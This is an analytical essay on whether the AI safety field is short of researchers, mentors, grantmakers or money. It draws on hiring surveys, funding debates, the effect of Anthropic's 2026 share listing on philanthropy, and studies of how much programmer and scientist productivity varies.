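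The company figures are probably the weakest. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson's (2026) column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 200 of them at OpenAI. McAleese has 85 for the first three companies combined and doesn't list xAI. Using Olson's figure instead would raise the technical total from 600 to nearly 900. But neither count has a precise definition of safety work, and OpenAI's 200 may include many people whom McAleese would leave out.

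In spring 2026, Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that support people entering the field, wrote of "a few thousand researchers". A commenter on *PSA*, a June 2026 LessWrong post about who works on alignment, counted a few hundred people working on it directly. These figures don't necessarily conflict, since they cover different groups. The best guess for technical safety in the broad sense is probably between 600 and a few thousand people.

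Even at the top of that range, there are too few new posts for all the fellows. McAleese's model has technical staff growing by 21 percent a year, or about 126 extra people in a field of 600 and 630 in a field of 3,000. Some of the 2,000 fellows will replace people who leave, while others will go into policy or return to their studies. Some are also counted more than once, but *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, a study of more than 600 alumni, found only 13 who had gone directly between MATS and another programme, SPAR, too few for double counting to explain much of the gap. Unless the field is growing far faster than anyone has measured, most fellows won't find a new research post, and paying to train more people at the same level looks like a poor use of money.

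### Who is answering the question

Most of this evidence comes from organisations with a stake in the answer. MATS trains researchers, depends on donations, and ended its report on the late-2025 interviews by asking for them. Kairos and Constellation announced their new residency for generalists, such as managers, organisers and grantmakers, in the same post that called generalists the binding constraint. They may well be right, since people who run such programmes see more candidates than almost anyone else. Zurek, who had been in the field for four months, warns that the review relies heavily on MATS and its co-director Ryan Kidd.

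The interviews are weak evidence for large spending decisions. MATS chose the interviewees for the late-2025 study from its own knowledge of the field, and Teichman describes the result as a synthesis of impressions. The 2024 interviewees spoke anonymously, so outsiders can't check whether an organisation that asked for iterators later hired any, or what it offered to pay. A reader of *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* complained that such surveys question only insiders, even though older industries have had to solve similar hiring problems. The reader also suspected that inexperienced organisations can't define what they need and so write the wrong job descriptions.

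In an interview with Jacob Haimes on the podcast *Into AI Safety*, Kidd called mentorship the main bottleneck in AI safety. But he also said that 275 people had applied to be mentors in MATS's summer programme and that MATS had turned down about 80 percent of them. He estimated that 100 to 150 of the rejected mentors were above the programme's standard, and he passes their names on to other programmes. If each of them could take two fellows, they could supervise 200 to 300 more people. Something other than the number of willing mentors was therefore limiting MATS, perhaps money, office space or staff.

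The two claims can both be true, because advising a fellow for ten weeks is a much smaller commitment than managing an employee for years, and Teichman's interviewees were mostly talking about managing. A donor who hears that the field lacks mentors should find out which kind, because advisers for fellows seem to be available if someone pays for more places.

Better data would settle some of this. Zurek lists missing information, including a reliable count of people working in the field, the hiring needs of policy organisations and most funders, and any evidence on whether there are enough leaders and founders. Little is also known about how many fellows from programmes other than MATS stay in the field.

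### When the approach itself may be wrong

Employers can report which posts they want to fill, but not which new organisations should exist. A reader of the 2024 study compared asking existing organisations how many connectors they need to asking a company how many CEOs it wants. The authors replied that they had deliberately said little about the needs of new organisations. This is a large omission, because most of the small organisations they describe formed around one connector's idea and would not exist to hire iterators without it.

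Iterators are useful once somebody has found a sound approach, but if nobody has, they may just explore a dead end more thoroughly. *PSA* says that very few people work directly on how to align superintelligent AI. Most of the field does things like testing current models and planning how to contain them. *PSA* doesn't call this a mistake, but a commenter explained why someone might: methods that work on today's models may work only because those models are weak.

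The commenter who had counted a few hundred alignment researchers disagreed. Better ways to supervise models and a better understanding of how they generalise from training will probably remain useful as systems improve. The commenter agreed that the field underrates foundational work, but thought it would be "a huge mistake" to conclude that incremental progress doesn't help.

A MATS author had answered a milder version of the objection in 2024. A reader suggested that if a hundred people were already working on interpretability, they would have taken the easy problems, so more iterators would add less. The author replied that interviewees often asked for something like 50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them and one or two connectors. The author thought each line of research could probably absorb more than a hundred iterators if it had the managers and, to a lesser extent, the money,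 and compared AI safety to a period in physics when, as Paul Dirac reportedly said, second-rate physicists could do first-rate work. The advice was meant for the next few months. The author would choose five iterators, one amplifier and one connector over thirty iterators.

That deals fairly well with diminishing returns but not with the worry about dead ends. Dirac's second-rate physicists could do first-rate work because they had a new theory that was right. The author lists "the immaturity of the paradigm" among the similarities, which seems to point the other way. A stronger reply is elsewhere in the study, where the authors say that iterators with enough experience often do well in connector roles. If so, hiring iterators also produces connectors, although slowly.

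The study's scope probably skewed the result too. Its definition of technical AI safety favours work with a strong experimental basis, and a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Talent needs in technical AI safety* objected that pure mathematics and careful philosophy should be included. People in those areas are the most likely to think that the field needs new ideas more than it needs more people.

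### A good mentor is also a rare hire

Teichman's interviewees most wanted people who can set a research agenda, work without supervision and contribute immediately. The Singularity Institute was looking for fairly similar people. MATS is fairly elitist too. Kidd says it picks the strongest applicants, not those who would improve most, because the strongest will be able to lead research and supervise others soonest. Kairos and Constellation think the returns from additional researchers are falling, "especially outside the top 10% of research talent". Much of the disagreement is about how such rare people should spend their time.

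Suppose a senior researcher working alone produces as much as five ordinary researchers, and supervising four juniors would take half the senior researcher's time. Each junior produces nothing unsupervised and as much as one ordinary researcher with supervision. Supervising them then adds the work of four ordinary researchers and loses the work of 2.5. If the senior researcher produced as much as ten, supervising would lose the work of five, and the employer should leave them to their research. The break-even point is eight. This calculation ignores the juniors' salaries, which favour working alone, and whatever the juniors learn, which favours supervising. Still, the case for making an exceptional researcher a mentor depends on how much they would produce alone.

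Zurek points out that a good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher. In 2024, yams and colleagues thought the wider economy had plenty of suitable managers and that organisations often hired them successfully with little background in AI safety. Two years later, Kairos and Constellation reported that a non-research post might attract hundreds of applicants but only zero to five who met the core requirements, while research posts attracted dozens of qualified people. These requirements include strong commitment to the mission and real knowledge of the field, which rule out most experienced managers.

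Employers may be right to insist on those requirements, but they could also relax them. Google DeepMind has separated managing people from leading research, which makes both jobs easier to fill. Pay may also contribute to the shortage. Zurek notes that technical jobs typically pay better than jobs organising and building up the field, and that founding or leading an AI safety organisation often brings no more reward than becoming a researcher. Until employers have tried paying managers more than the researchers they manage, it is hard to know how much of the shortage is due to a lack of people who could do the job.

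## The case that money, or the people who give it out, is the limit

Donors and employers have argued since at least 2015 over whether money can buy the people AI safety needs. At that time, many members of the effective altruism movement, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, planned to take well-paid jobs and donate part of their salaries. 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) argued that the movement thought too much about money and urged more members to work on causes directly. It says a cause lacks a type of talent when one more paid worker of that type would produce much more progress than a donation equal to the worker's salary. This can be true only if such workers are hard to hire at that salary, since otherwise the donation could pay for one.

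AI safety was one of the examples. Elon Musk had recently given $10 million for safety research, and the funder Open Philanthropy had added $1 million, which it thought would cover the remaining good proposals. 80,000 Hours knew of billionaires who wanted to pay safety researchers but thought there were too few good ones. It doubted that higher salaries would help much, because few people were interested and the skills took many years to learn. That was a fair point about hiring in 2016, but it is weaker for hiring in 2026, because salaries advertised in 2015 could have influenced what students chose to study.

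80,000 Hours later qualified the idea in *Think twice before talking about talent gaps*, which says that fields are rarely short of talent in general and usually lack particular skills. *EA doesn't have a talent gap*, a 2018 reply to the debate, adds that shortages of money and people differ a lot between causes.

### What organisations said a hire was worth

80,000 Hours tried to measure the shortage by asking the leaders of effective altruist organisations, some of them AI safety groups, about their recent hires. How much money would they want today in return for a typical recent hire stopping work, for them or anyone else, for three years? 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) and its successor, *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), report these answers:

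| | Median, 2017 | Median, 2018 | 10th to 90th percentile, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior hire | $1 million | $3 million | $380,000 to $20 million |
| Junior hire | $250,000 | $450,000 | $60,000 to $3.2 million |

The senior median tripled in a year while the average fell from $8.2 million to $7.4 million. About 25 people answered, so a few of them changing their minds could explain both shifts.

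Eighteen respondents in 2018 also said how much Open Philanthropy should pay to gain one more person able to get a technical safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI. The median answer was $2.5 million. That covers a whole career, because the person would otherwise never have joined the movement. Spread over twenty years, it comes to $125,000 a year.

When the leaders chose the skills that their own organisations and the movement would need most over the next five years, they mentioned operations 41 times, expertise in machine learning or AI 30 times, and software development only 6 times. 80,000 Hours suspected that the movement already had plenty of software developers.

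Leaders' answers to two other questions also suggested that talent was scarcer than funding, but the gap in 2017 was much smaller than one would expect from people who value a single employee at millions of dollars. That year the median leader thought that doubling the organisation's funding for three years would let it do 28 percent more good, and that doubling its quality-adjusted pool of applicants would let it do 40 percent more. In 2018, on a scale from 0 to 4, leaders rated their shortage of talent at 2.8 on average and their shortage of funding at 1.5.

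80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019) advises against relying on the dollar values that organisations gave for their recent hires. Most respondents seem to have thought about the question for only a couple of minutes, and some may have had the previous year's results in mind. Keeping a trained employee also saves an organisation from having to find another, so looking for the next hire could be worth quite a bit less. Perhaps most importantly, the question offered money to the respondent's own organisation. A charity that can raise funds whenever it likes has little use for another million dollars, so it will name a high price even for a fairly ordinary employee.

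One of the explanations does favour exceptional hires. Suppose every hire takes up $100,000 worth of a manager's time each year. Someone who produces $150,000 of value then adds $50,000, while someone who produces $110,000 adds only $10,000. The first person is worth five times as much, despite producing only 36 percent more. This result depends heavily on the cost of management, and if that falls to $50,000, the first person is worth only 1.7 times as much.

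Later surveys have not had many more respondents. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey* asked 25 people about the value of hires, and a shorter version for other organisations got only seven replies.

### If people are scarce, why not pay more?

By 2021 the effective altruism movement looked very rich. 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021) estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to all its causes, including $16.5 billion from the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Donors were giving out only about $420 million a year. As a rough illustration, 80,000 Hours supposed that $50 billion could yield $1 billion a year indefinitely, while employing 30 percent of 7,500 committed people at $100,000 each would cost $225 million a year. That would leave $775 million a year with nobody in the movement to spend it on, although donors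 could still hire people outside it.

*Have You Tried Hiring People?* (2022), a LessWrong post, argued that if organisations had billions of dollars and too few qualified applicants, they should raise salaries until enough people applied. It quoted Yudkowsky's own argument for paying full-time specialists and reproduced a long exchange about MIRI from the blog *Astral Codex Ten*.

In that exchange Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, said that MIRI had a huge amount of funding and was desperate for more useful research. He suggested that money didn't help much because judging research takes a lot of expert time, so funding more of it takes up more time from people who are already scarce. He also thought that few able people cared much about money, since six-figure salaries had not attracted many applicants with good track records. He admitted that he found the situation a mystery.

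Other commenters who had looked at MIRI's job advertisement found the lack of applicants less mysterious. MIRI recommended that applicants attend a workshop, go to several meetups and publish new ideas on its forum before getting a job. One reader spent ten minutes looking for the date of the next workshop and couldn't find it. He suggested hiring a search firm, which he thought would cost $50,000 to $100,000 per recruit. Another reader was astonished to hear that the work paid six figures and said he might have signed up. This is only one anecdote, but it weakens Kokotajlo's inference from the lack of applicants, because other potential applicants may not have known the salary either.

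Commenters in the thread also suggested ways around the reviewing problem. Daniel Kirmani proposed paying many people for research, checking a random sample of it thoroughly, and rewarding those whose work did well. If a report takes ten hours to check, checking ten out of fifty takes 100 hours of expert time instead of 500. Somebody would still have to recognise good work, and a single important result might well be among the forty unread reports. Others proposed $10 million prizes, or paying the mathematician Terence Tao $500,000 to spend half the year on alignment. Kokotajlo replied that people had suggested the Tao idea many times but didn't say whether anyone had tried it.

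In the 2017 survey, employers gave reasons for not raising pay. Several said they would have to raise everyone's salary to be fair to existing staff. One guessed that a 50 percent rise would bring in about 10 percent more hires and increase total costs by about 30 percent. Another said qualified people "just don't really exist".

The need to pay staff fairly helps explain why employers report shortages but don't raise salaries. Take an organisation with ten employees on $100,000 each, which can attract an eleventh only by offering $150,000. If it then has to pay everyone $150,000, the new hire costs $150,000 plus ten rises of $50,000, or $650,000 a year. An employer who thinks the person is worth $400,000 a year will truthfully report a severe shortage and still refuse to raise salaries. *Have You Tried Hiring People?* is right that money could fill the post, but filling it would cost far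 more than the advertised salary. A donor may see it differently from the employer, since most of the extra money goes to people already working on AI safety, who may stay longer because of it. One-off prizes and fixed-term fellowships might also avoid some of the problem. This example doesn't show how many more people higher pay would attract.

### After FTX

In 2021, 80,000 Hours warned that FTX's value could easily fall by 80 percent. FTX collapsed in November 2022. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Some comments on recent FTX related events* that it would have to consider many more projects and fund a smaller share of them if the FTX Foundation stopped giving.

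In *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now* (July 2023), the alignment researcher John Wentworth reported that the shortage had switched from people to money. He wrote that grantmakers had said for years that they could fund every project they found promising and still have money left over, but that this had reversed in the previous month or two. Wentworth was relying mostly on word of mouth, but *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* cites a September 2023 estimate that the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants, would fall short by $450,000 a month for the next six months.

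One commenter on Wentworth's post said that the Open Philanthropy staff they had spoken to blamed a lack of qualified grantmakers instead. Another commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy had publicly raised its standards for funding, as a funder short of money would.

Both accounts could be true of different applicants. The same comments give figures for AI safety grants in 2022:

| Funder | Number of grants | Total | Average grant |
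|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 53 | over $70 million | about $1.3 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 135 | about $5 million | about $38,000 |

One commenter suspected that it was easier for an established organisation to get $1 million than for an individual to get $10,000. Both grants take a similar amount of administrative work, and a funder already knows whether it trusts the organisation. A grantmaker with time for only twenty decisions can give out far more money by making large grants. A shortage of grantmakers then looks like a shortage of money to people whose projects are small or unfamiliar.

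An employee of FAR, an AI safety research organisation, wrote that it could definitely use more funding. FAR would still have preferred another good hire to another donor, but by much less than before. People with high earning potential and limited aptitude for safety research might now do more good by donating.

### The grantmaker shortage

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser was looking for mathematicians to build a Friendly AI. He now works for Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. His post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2026 under the name lukeprog, argues that grantmakers are the scarcest people in the field. Coefficient Giving expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 with money from its main funding partner, Good Ventures. Muehlhauser estimates that a new grantmaker would give out more than $30 million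 in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If Coefficient Giving hired one fewer grantmaker, that money would usually go unspent for another year. It often hired fewer people in a round than it had planned.

Coefficient Giving's staff spend much of their work looking for gaps in the field, such as the lack of a credible scorecard for AI companies, then finding a founder and helping set up an organisation to fill each one. This takes far more staff time per dollar than reading applications, and Coefficient Giving closed one of its open calls for proposals to make time for it.

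The $30 million overstates the value of the hire, because most of the money would presumably be granted later anyway. In the 2018 survey, the median leader treated a donation now as worth 16 percent more than the same donation a year later. At that rate, granting the $30 million one year sooner gains about $4.8 million. 80,000 Hours had very little confidence in the rate, but even at 5 percent the gain would be $1.5 million, well above any likely salary. These figures assume that a new grantmaker would find projects as good as those the money would otherwise have funded.

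Scott Alexander, who writes *Astral Codex Ten*, doubted that the money had to wait. He said he could immediately name five organisations that could each absorb an extra $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. Together that is $50 million, more than the minimum Muehlhauser expected a new grantmaker to move in a year. Alexander also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires people, sometimes including him, for a month or two to direct millions of dollars. He argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and that if it doesn't, the fund is doing harm and should stop.

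Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave several reasons why a good organisation might still have a funding gap. It might want money from other funders to avoid depending on Coefficient Giving. Extra money might do some good, but less than Coefficient Giving requires. Or it might have found new uses for money since its last grant, or be waiting for a review that nobody had time to do. Another commenter noted that Coefficient Giving had already funded almost all of Alexander's five, most of them within the past year.

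The last two reasons support Muehlhauser's case, since more staff would get money to those groups sooner. The second weakens it, because if Coefficient Giving is holding money back in the hope of finding something better, a shortage of staff isn't the only cause of the delay. A reader suggested a partial remedy that would take little effort. Coefficient Giving could tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which reason applied to each applicant, so that the fund could concentrate on groups that Coefficient Giving liked but hadn't got round to.

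Marcus Abramovitch questioned whether there is a shortage of grantmakers. Extrapolating from McAleese's counts of the field, he estimated that about 1,400 people worked full-time on AI safety. He assumed 50 full-time grantmakers, which gives 28 workers for each. If the average organisation has ten staff, a grantmaker has about three organisations to look after, and some of those only need a renewal. Many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and don't need grants.

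A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the ratio was the wrong one because what matters is how many people could work on AI safety if funded. Renewals can also involve helping an organisation with its plans and key hires. Abramovitch wasn't convinced. He said that if there were one grantmaker for every worker, everyone would agree that some grantmakers should do the work themselves. He added that if there is plenty of money but few good projects, that might be a reason for grantmakers to start some.

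His ratio is a useful check, but it doesn't show whether more grantmakers are needed, because that depends on what they do. Even if the field had 3,000 workers, there would be only 60 for each grantmaker, which doesn't sound overwhelming for people who mostly renew grants. But 28 may be plenty for people who recruit founders and design new organisations. Aaron Scher, another commenter, said that the value of extra grantmakers depends mainly on whether this active approach works, and that he hadn't seen good enough evidence to be confident that it does. Muehlhauser says that Coefficient Giving has had strong success with it, but his post doesn't give results that an outsider could check.

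### Fifteen hundred applicants

Coefficient Giving extended its deadline in May because it had too few applications. It eventually received more than 1,500, according to a rejection email that one applicant quoted in June. The email said the strongest candidates had prior exposure to fields such as AI safety or biosecurity, proposed good projects and did well on a short assignment.

Unsuccessful applicants were understandably annoyed. If Coefficient Giving can't find a handful of grantmakers among 1,500 people, either the job is extraordinarily difficult or the organization's standards are too high. Muehlhauser said the organization doesn't hire below its bar, partly because managers' time is scarce too. Robi Rahman replied that it should hire more managers. Muehlhauser had also said that several people hired straight from university, or during or soon after graduate school, had moved a lot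 of money within 18 months. A later commenter pointed out that they had all been to Harvard or Oxford.

A weaker grantmaker could waste $30 million or fund something harmful, so a high hiring bar may be justified. But a funder could give less experienced people smaller budgets. Peter Slattery suggested letting promising applicants make very small grants, or work part-time, and giving larger budgets to those who did well. This would also test whether Coefficient Giving's interviews and assignments pick out the right people, which nobody can learn from rejected applicants because they don't make grants for it.

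Funders could also keep the same staff and investigate each grant less thoroughly. A commenter called Buhl asked why Coefficient Giving didn't do this, and Julian Hazell, one of its grantmakers, said that AI safety funders had already become less rigorous over the past year. How much harm this does depends on how good grantmakers' judgment is. In the 2023 discussion, one person feared that $100 billion a year of government money, handed out by people who didn't understand the problem, would fill the field with useless projects, and that the researchers on them would then set the standard for everyone else. Someone else replied that most AI safety grants already rested on superficial signs of quality, and that giving money out indiscriminately would probably not be much worse. A funder could test this by giving small grants to a random sample of the applicants it was about to reject and comparing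 the results a few years later.

The argument for grantmakers is much like the argument for exceptional researchers. In both, an employer has money and many applicants, thinks very few of them are good enough, and asks outsiders to trust its judgment. The main difference is that a grantmaker's work can be worth nothing if there are no good people to fund. Muehlhauser acknowledges that founders are scarce too, though he says grantmakers can find more of them by searching longer.

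### Money at the end of 2026

Much more money may be on the way. Muehlhauser writes in his post that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years. Anthropic, which listed its shares on November 19, 2026, is a large new source. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* (2026) reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity and that the company has pledged 5 percent of its shares.

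The 5 percent will go to a public benefit fund that Anthropic will own. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson 2026) values it at $100 billion if the company is worth $2 trillion. Anthropic also used to match early employees' donations three to one, so an employee who gave $1 million could direct $4 million to charity. About half of its staff now take part in donation matching. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation has a stake in OpenAI worth about $130 billion.

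These figures change quickly. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and fell closer to $1 trillion within days. A 5% stake therefore fell from $88 billion towards $50 billion. Holders also can't turn all their shares into cash at once, because companies commonly bar founders and employees from selling for some months after a listing, and selling a very large stake in a short time drives down the price.

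It is unclear how much of the money will reach AI safety. Anthropic says its own safety research will continue inside the company and the fund is for other kinds of giving. It mentions dealing with AI's effects on jobs as one possible use. The fund won't pay for lobbying or political campaigns, which rules out some of the policy work that might give safety researchers more time. The co-founders and employees seem more likely than the fund to support outside safety groups, using their own money, given their close ties to effective altruism. But even 1 percent of a $100 billion fund would equal Coefficient Giving's planned AI grants for 2026.

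Some groups may not want money tied to Anthropic. Nolan describes a bitter split between the company and parts of the AI safety field, some of whose prominent members now see Anthropic as a threat. An organisation that evaluates Anthropic's models or campaigns against its plans has a reason to look for other donors.

### How much society should spend

All these sums are far smaller than those the economist Charles Jones considers in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). Jones starts from the value economists put on preventing a death, about $10 million in the United States. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is then worth 0.01 × $10 million = $100,000 per person, which is more than the country produces per person in a year. Spread over twenty years, that would justify spending more than 5 percent of national income every year. For comparison, Jones estimates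 that the United States gave up about 4 percent of a year's output to deal with Covid-19, which posed a risk of death of roughly 0.3 percent.

This relies on people wanting to stay alive, not on concern for future generations. It also assumes that AI poses a risk of about that size and that money can reduce it. If spending $100,000 per person removed only a tenth of a 1 percent risk, it would buy just $10,000 worth of safety. If spending achieved nothing, the right amount would be zero however large the danger, and the right amount is zero in some of Jones's simulations.

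One percent of US output is about $300 billion a year, or 300 times what Coefficient Giving planned to spend on AI in 2026. On Jones's reasoning, total spending is probably far too low. But today's researchers, managers and grantmakers could not use 300 times as much money next year. Jones's argument therefore supports a long programme of training people and building institutions more than it supports the view that existing safety groups are short of money.

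### Who lacks money and who lacks people

Coefficient Giving clearly lacks people more than money, at least by its own standards. MIRI seems to have been in the same position in 2022, although a better job advertisement might have helped. 80,000 Hours found that larger organisations generally reported worse talent shortages. Funders also know these organisations best, and many need senior staff to supervise the juniors they could already afford.

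Small and unfamiliar projects are more likely to lack money, because checking them takes a lot of a grantmaker's time for each dollar granted. Established groups that want a second funder are also more likely to be short of money. Muehlhauser himself wrote that money from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, is less scarce than money from elsewhere, so a dollar from an independent donor may be worth more to these groups. Groups that lobby governments also can't get money from Anthropic's fund.

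The value of funding an exceptional researcher depends a lot on how the researcher would otherwise get paid. If the researcher already has a good offer from a well-funded organisation, the donor's money mostly saves that organisation a salary. If the researcher is little known and waiting for a small grant, the donor may be able to get the work started months earlier. A donor who knows the researcher's work well enough to judge it can do this without taking up a grantmaker's time.

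## How far the best programmers and scientists outproduce the rest

An exceptional researcher is worth paying for instead of several good ones only if they produce far more and the employer can identify them before hiring. The usual figure for the difference among programmers is tenfold, and some people put it much higher. According to a post at Communications of the ACM, Eustace, a Google vice president, put it at 300, but he was talking about how valuable people are, which may include business sense as well as code. *Individual Productivity Variation in Software Development*, from the software consultancy Construx, defends the tenfold figure and traces it to a 1960s experiment.

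### Twelve programmers in 1968

*Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (Sackman, Erikson and Grant, 1968) tested whether programmers worked faster when they could use a computer directly ("online") than when they had to hand in each job and wait two hours for the result ("offline"). Twelve programmers with an average of seven years' experience each wrote and debugged two programs. One, called Algebra, calculated the value of equations that a user typed in. The other found the only path through a maze of 400 cells. Each programmer debugged one program online and the other offline.

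Debugging did go faster online, but the differences between people were more striking. The slowest programmer took 170 hours to debug Algebra and the fastest took 6, a ratio of 28 to 1. For the maze program the ratio was 26 to 1. Sackman and colleagues worried mainly about bad programmers. One bad programmer could use up as much time or money as 5, 10 or 20 good ones, so they thought employers would save a lot by screening such people out.

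Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, found that the 28:1 ratio mixes programmers who worked online with programmers who waited two hours for each run. Within either group, the largest ratio is 14 to 1. Three of the twelve programmers wrote in assembly language, which spells out the machine's individual instructions, and two of those three took longest of all. Without them, the ratio drops to 9.5 to 1.

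So a ratio close to ten to one holds only between the best and the worst of a handful of people. That ratio grows with the size of the group, because a larger group is more likely to include someone even slower. A donor is choosing between an excellent programmer and a good one, so this is also the wrong comparison for that decision.

Prechelt later collected working times for 61 tasks and 614 people. A typical person in the slowest quarter usually took 2 to 3 times as long as a typical person in the fastest quarter, and rarely more than 4 times as long. Many of the participants were computer science students, who have similar training, so a mixed group of professionals might differ more. Longer tasks didn't produce bigger differences and may have produced smaller ones, but most of the tasks took hours, while a research project takes months.

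### The same person on another task

Someone who finishes one task quickly may be a fast programmer or may have had a good day. To tell which, researchers have to time the same person on several tasks. William Nichols, in *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (2020), used records from a course in which programmers timed their own work, and selected 494 people who had all written the same ten programs in C.

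Nichols ranked 494 programmers on each of ten assignments. On a single assignment the slowest person took up to 55 times as long as the fastest, but the slowest and fastest were seldom the same people each time. A programmer's ten ranks spanned 249 places on average, half the list. Nichols attributes about half the variation to differences between programmers and the other half to changes in each programmer's own performance from one assignment to the next. He concludes that it is easy to find capable programmers but hard to find consistently superior ones.

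Nichols probably goes too far when he calls measurements of individuals "mostly noise". He reports that 415 of the 494 were slower than average at least once, which leaves 79 who never were. If speed were pure luck and 60 percent of people beat the average on each assignment (more than half, because a few very slow people raise the average time), the chance of beating it on all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. That would be about 3 people out of 494, far fewer than 79.

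Jørgensen, in *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions*, reanalysed the same records on a logarithmic scale, where a doubling counts the same wherever it starts. On that scale 63 percent of the variation is between people. The result also gives a rough answer to how good the best programmers are. The variance between people is 0.22, so the standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, is √0.22 = 0.47. If lasting differences follow a bell curve on this scale, a one-in-a-hundred programmer is 2.33 standard deviations above the middle and produces

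e^(0.47 × 2.33) ≈ 3

times as much as the median programmer. A one-in-a-thousand programmer produces 4.3 times as much. A factor of ten would take somebody who is roughly one in two million. Nobody should trust a curve from 494 people that far out, but on ordinary tasks the tenfold programmer looks very rare.

### What working times leave out

Jørgensen points out that whether it matters more to find the best people or to avoid the worst depends on whether the employer is paying for a single job or for a period of work. Suppose three programmers would take 5, 10 and 20 hours to do the same job. An employer who needs the job done once saves five hours by choosing the fastest programmer over the middle one, and loses ten by choosing the slowest. In a 40-hour week, though, the three would finish 8, 4 and 2 such jobs, so an employer paying a weekly salary gains four jobs by choosing the fastest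 and loses only two by choosing the slowest. A donor who funds a full-time researcher is also paying for a period of work, so finding excellent people matters more than Sackman and colleagues' advice implies.

Timings also leave out anyone who never solves the task, so they can understate how much people differ. In one of Jørgensen's datasets, 100 professional developers worked on five tasks, and only 15 produced an acceptable solution to the hardest one. Among those 15, a developer near the top was only about a quarter more productive than one near the bottom, which was the smallest gap on any of the five tasks.

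This seems to me the best argument the programming studies provide for hiring exceptional people, because much research is more like that fifth task than the other four.

If most good programmers can't solve a problem, hiring three of them for the price of one exceptional programmer may produce nothing. But an ability found in one developer in seven is too common to call genius, so the example supports setting a high hiring standard more than it supports searching for a genius.

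Workplace records show larger gaps than the experiments do. Jørgensen describes a study by Bryan (2012) of almost 200 programmers who worked on one company's software over 12 years. The top quarter completed 77 percent of the tasks, and one person completed 8.3 percent, about 17 times an equal share. Some of the others didn't work on the system full time, which inflates the figure, perhaps by a lot. *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (2015) repeats a more extreme story, in which a single programmer took over from a team of 80 on a critical project that was about to miss its deadline. The story may well be true, but people are less likely to repeat stories in which the lone replacement failed.

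Such gaps could arise partly because advantages multiply across the steps of a job. Jørgensen found that the spread of productivity fits that pattern better than one in which advantages add up. Someone who is 30 percent better than a colleague at each of five steps, such as choosing the problem, designing the program and finding the bugs, is 1.3⁵ ≈ 3.7 times as productive. The more steps a job has, the further apart people should be, and research has many steps. One very weak step can also ruin the output of someone who is brilliant at the others.

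### Papers per scientist

Scientists' output is more uneven than programmers' speed, at least if one counts papers. Alfred Lotka noticed in 1926 that the number of authors who write *n* papers is roughly the number who write one, divided by *n*²:

A(n) = A(1) / n²

If 10,000 people in a field write exactly one paper, about 2,500 write two, 1,111 write three, 100 write ten, and one writes a hundred. About 61 percent of all authors write only one.

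O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, looked at 490,185 researchers in 54 fields who had published at least once in a leading journal between January 2000 and June 2009. They tested whether a bell curve or a power law, the family of curves that includes Lotka's formula, better fitted the number of articles per person. The power law fitted better in every field. In agriculture, 460 of 25,006 researchers had ten or more articles, while a bell curve predicts about 35.

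The bell curve was a weak comparison, because few donors would have expected output to follow one. With agriculture's average of 1.9 articles and standard deviation of 2.5, it also implies that more than a fifth of the researchers published a negative number of articles. It predicts too few people with ten or more articles, while Lotka's formula predicts too many, about 1,600. The actual number lies between the two predictions.

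In *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) replied that the extreme skew may come from how O'Boyle and Aguinis measured performance. One of their points is that a sample taken from the upper end of a bell curve is itself skewed. Marritt, in *The performance distribution in your organisation is not the one you think*, picks this out as the key point. Height in the whole population follows a bell curve, but most people taller than 1.9 metres are only just over 1.9, and there are fewer and fewer at each greater height. Counting only researchers who have published in a leading journal could produce the same shape.

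O'Boyle and Aguinis gave each author full credit for an article, so their figures partly measure the size of people's teams. The head of a laboratory whose twenty staff put the head's name on every article would appear exceptionally productive. Output was also less skewed in the fields nearest to AI safety. The standard deviation was 77 percent of the average in computer science and 70 percent in mathematics, compared with 133 percent in agriculture.

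### Olympiad medallists

Muehlhauser's plan was for a Friendly AI team of people at the level of International Mathematical Olympiad medalists. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaulé (2020) compared the scores of people who competed in the Olympiad between 1981 and 2000 with their later work in mathematics. Each additional point, out of 42, was associated with 2.6 percent more papers and 4.5 percent more citations.

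A ten-point difference in olympiad score, very roughly the gap between one medal colour and the next, is associated with 1.026¹⁰ = 1.29 times as many papers and 1.045¹⁰ = 1.55 times as many citations. That is impressive for an exam taken by teenagers, particularly since everyone in the sample was already good enough to represent a country. Muehlhauser's readers underrated the olympiad as a predictor. Still, gains of 29 and 55 percent are much smaller than the difference the Singularity Institute hoped for.

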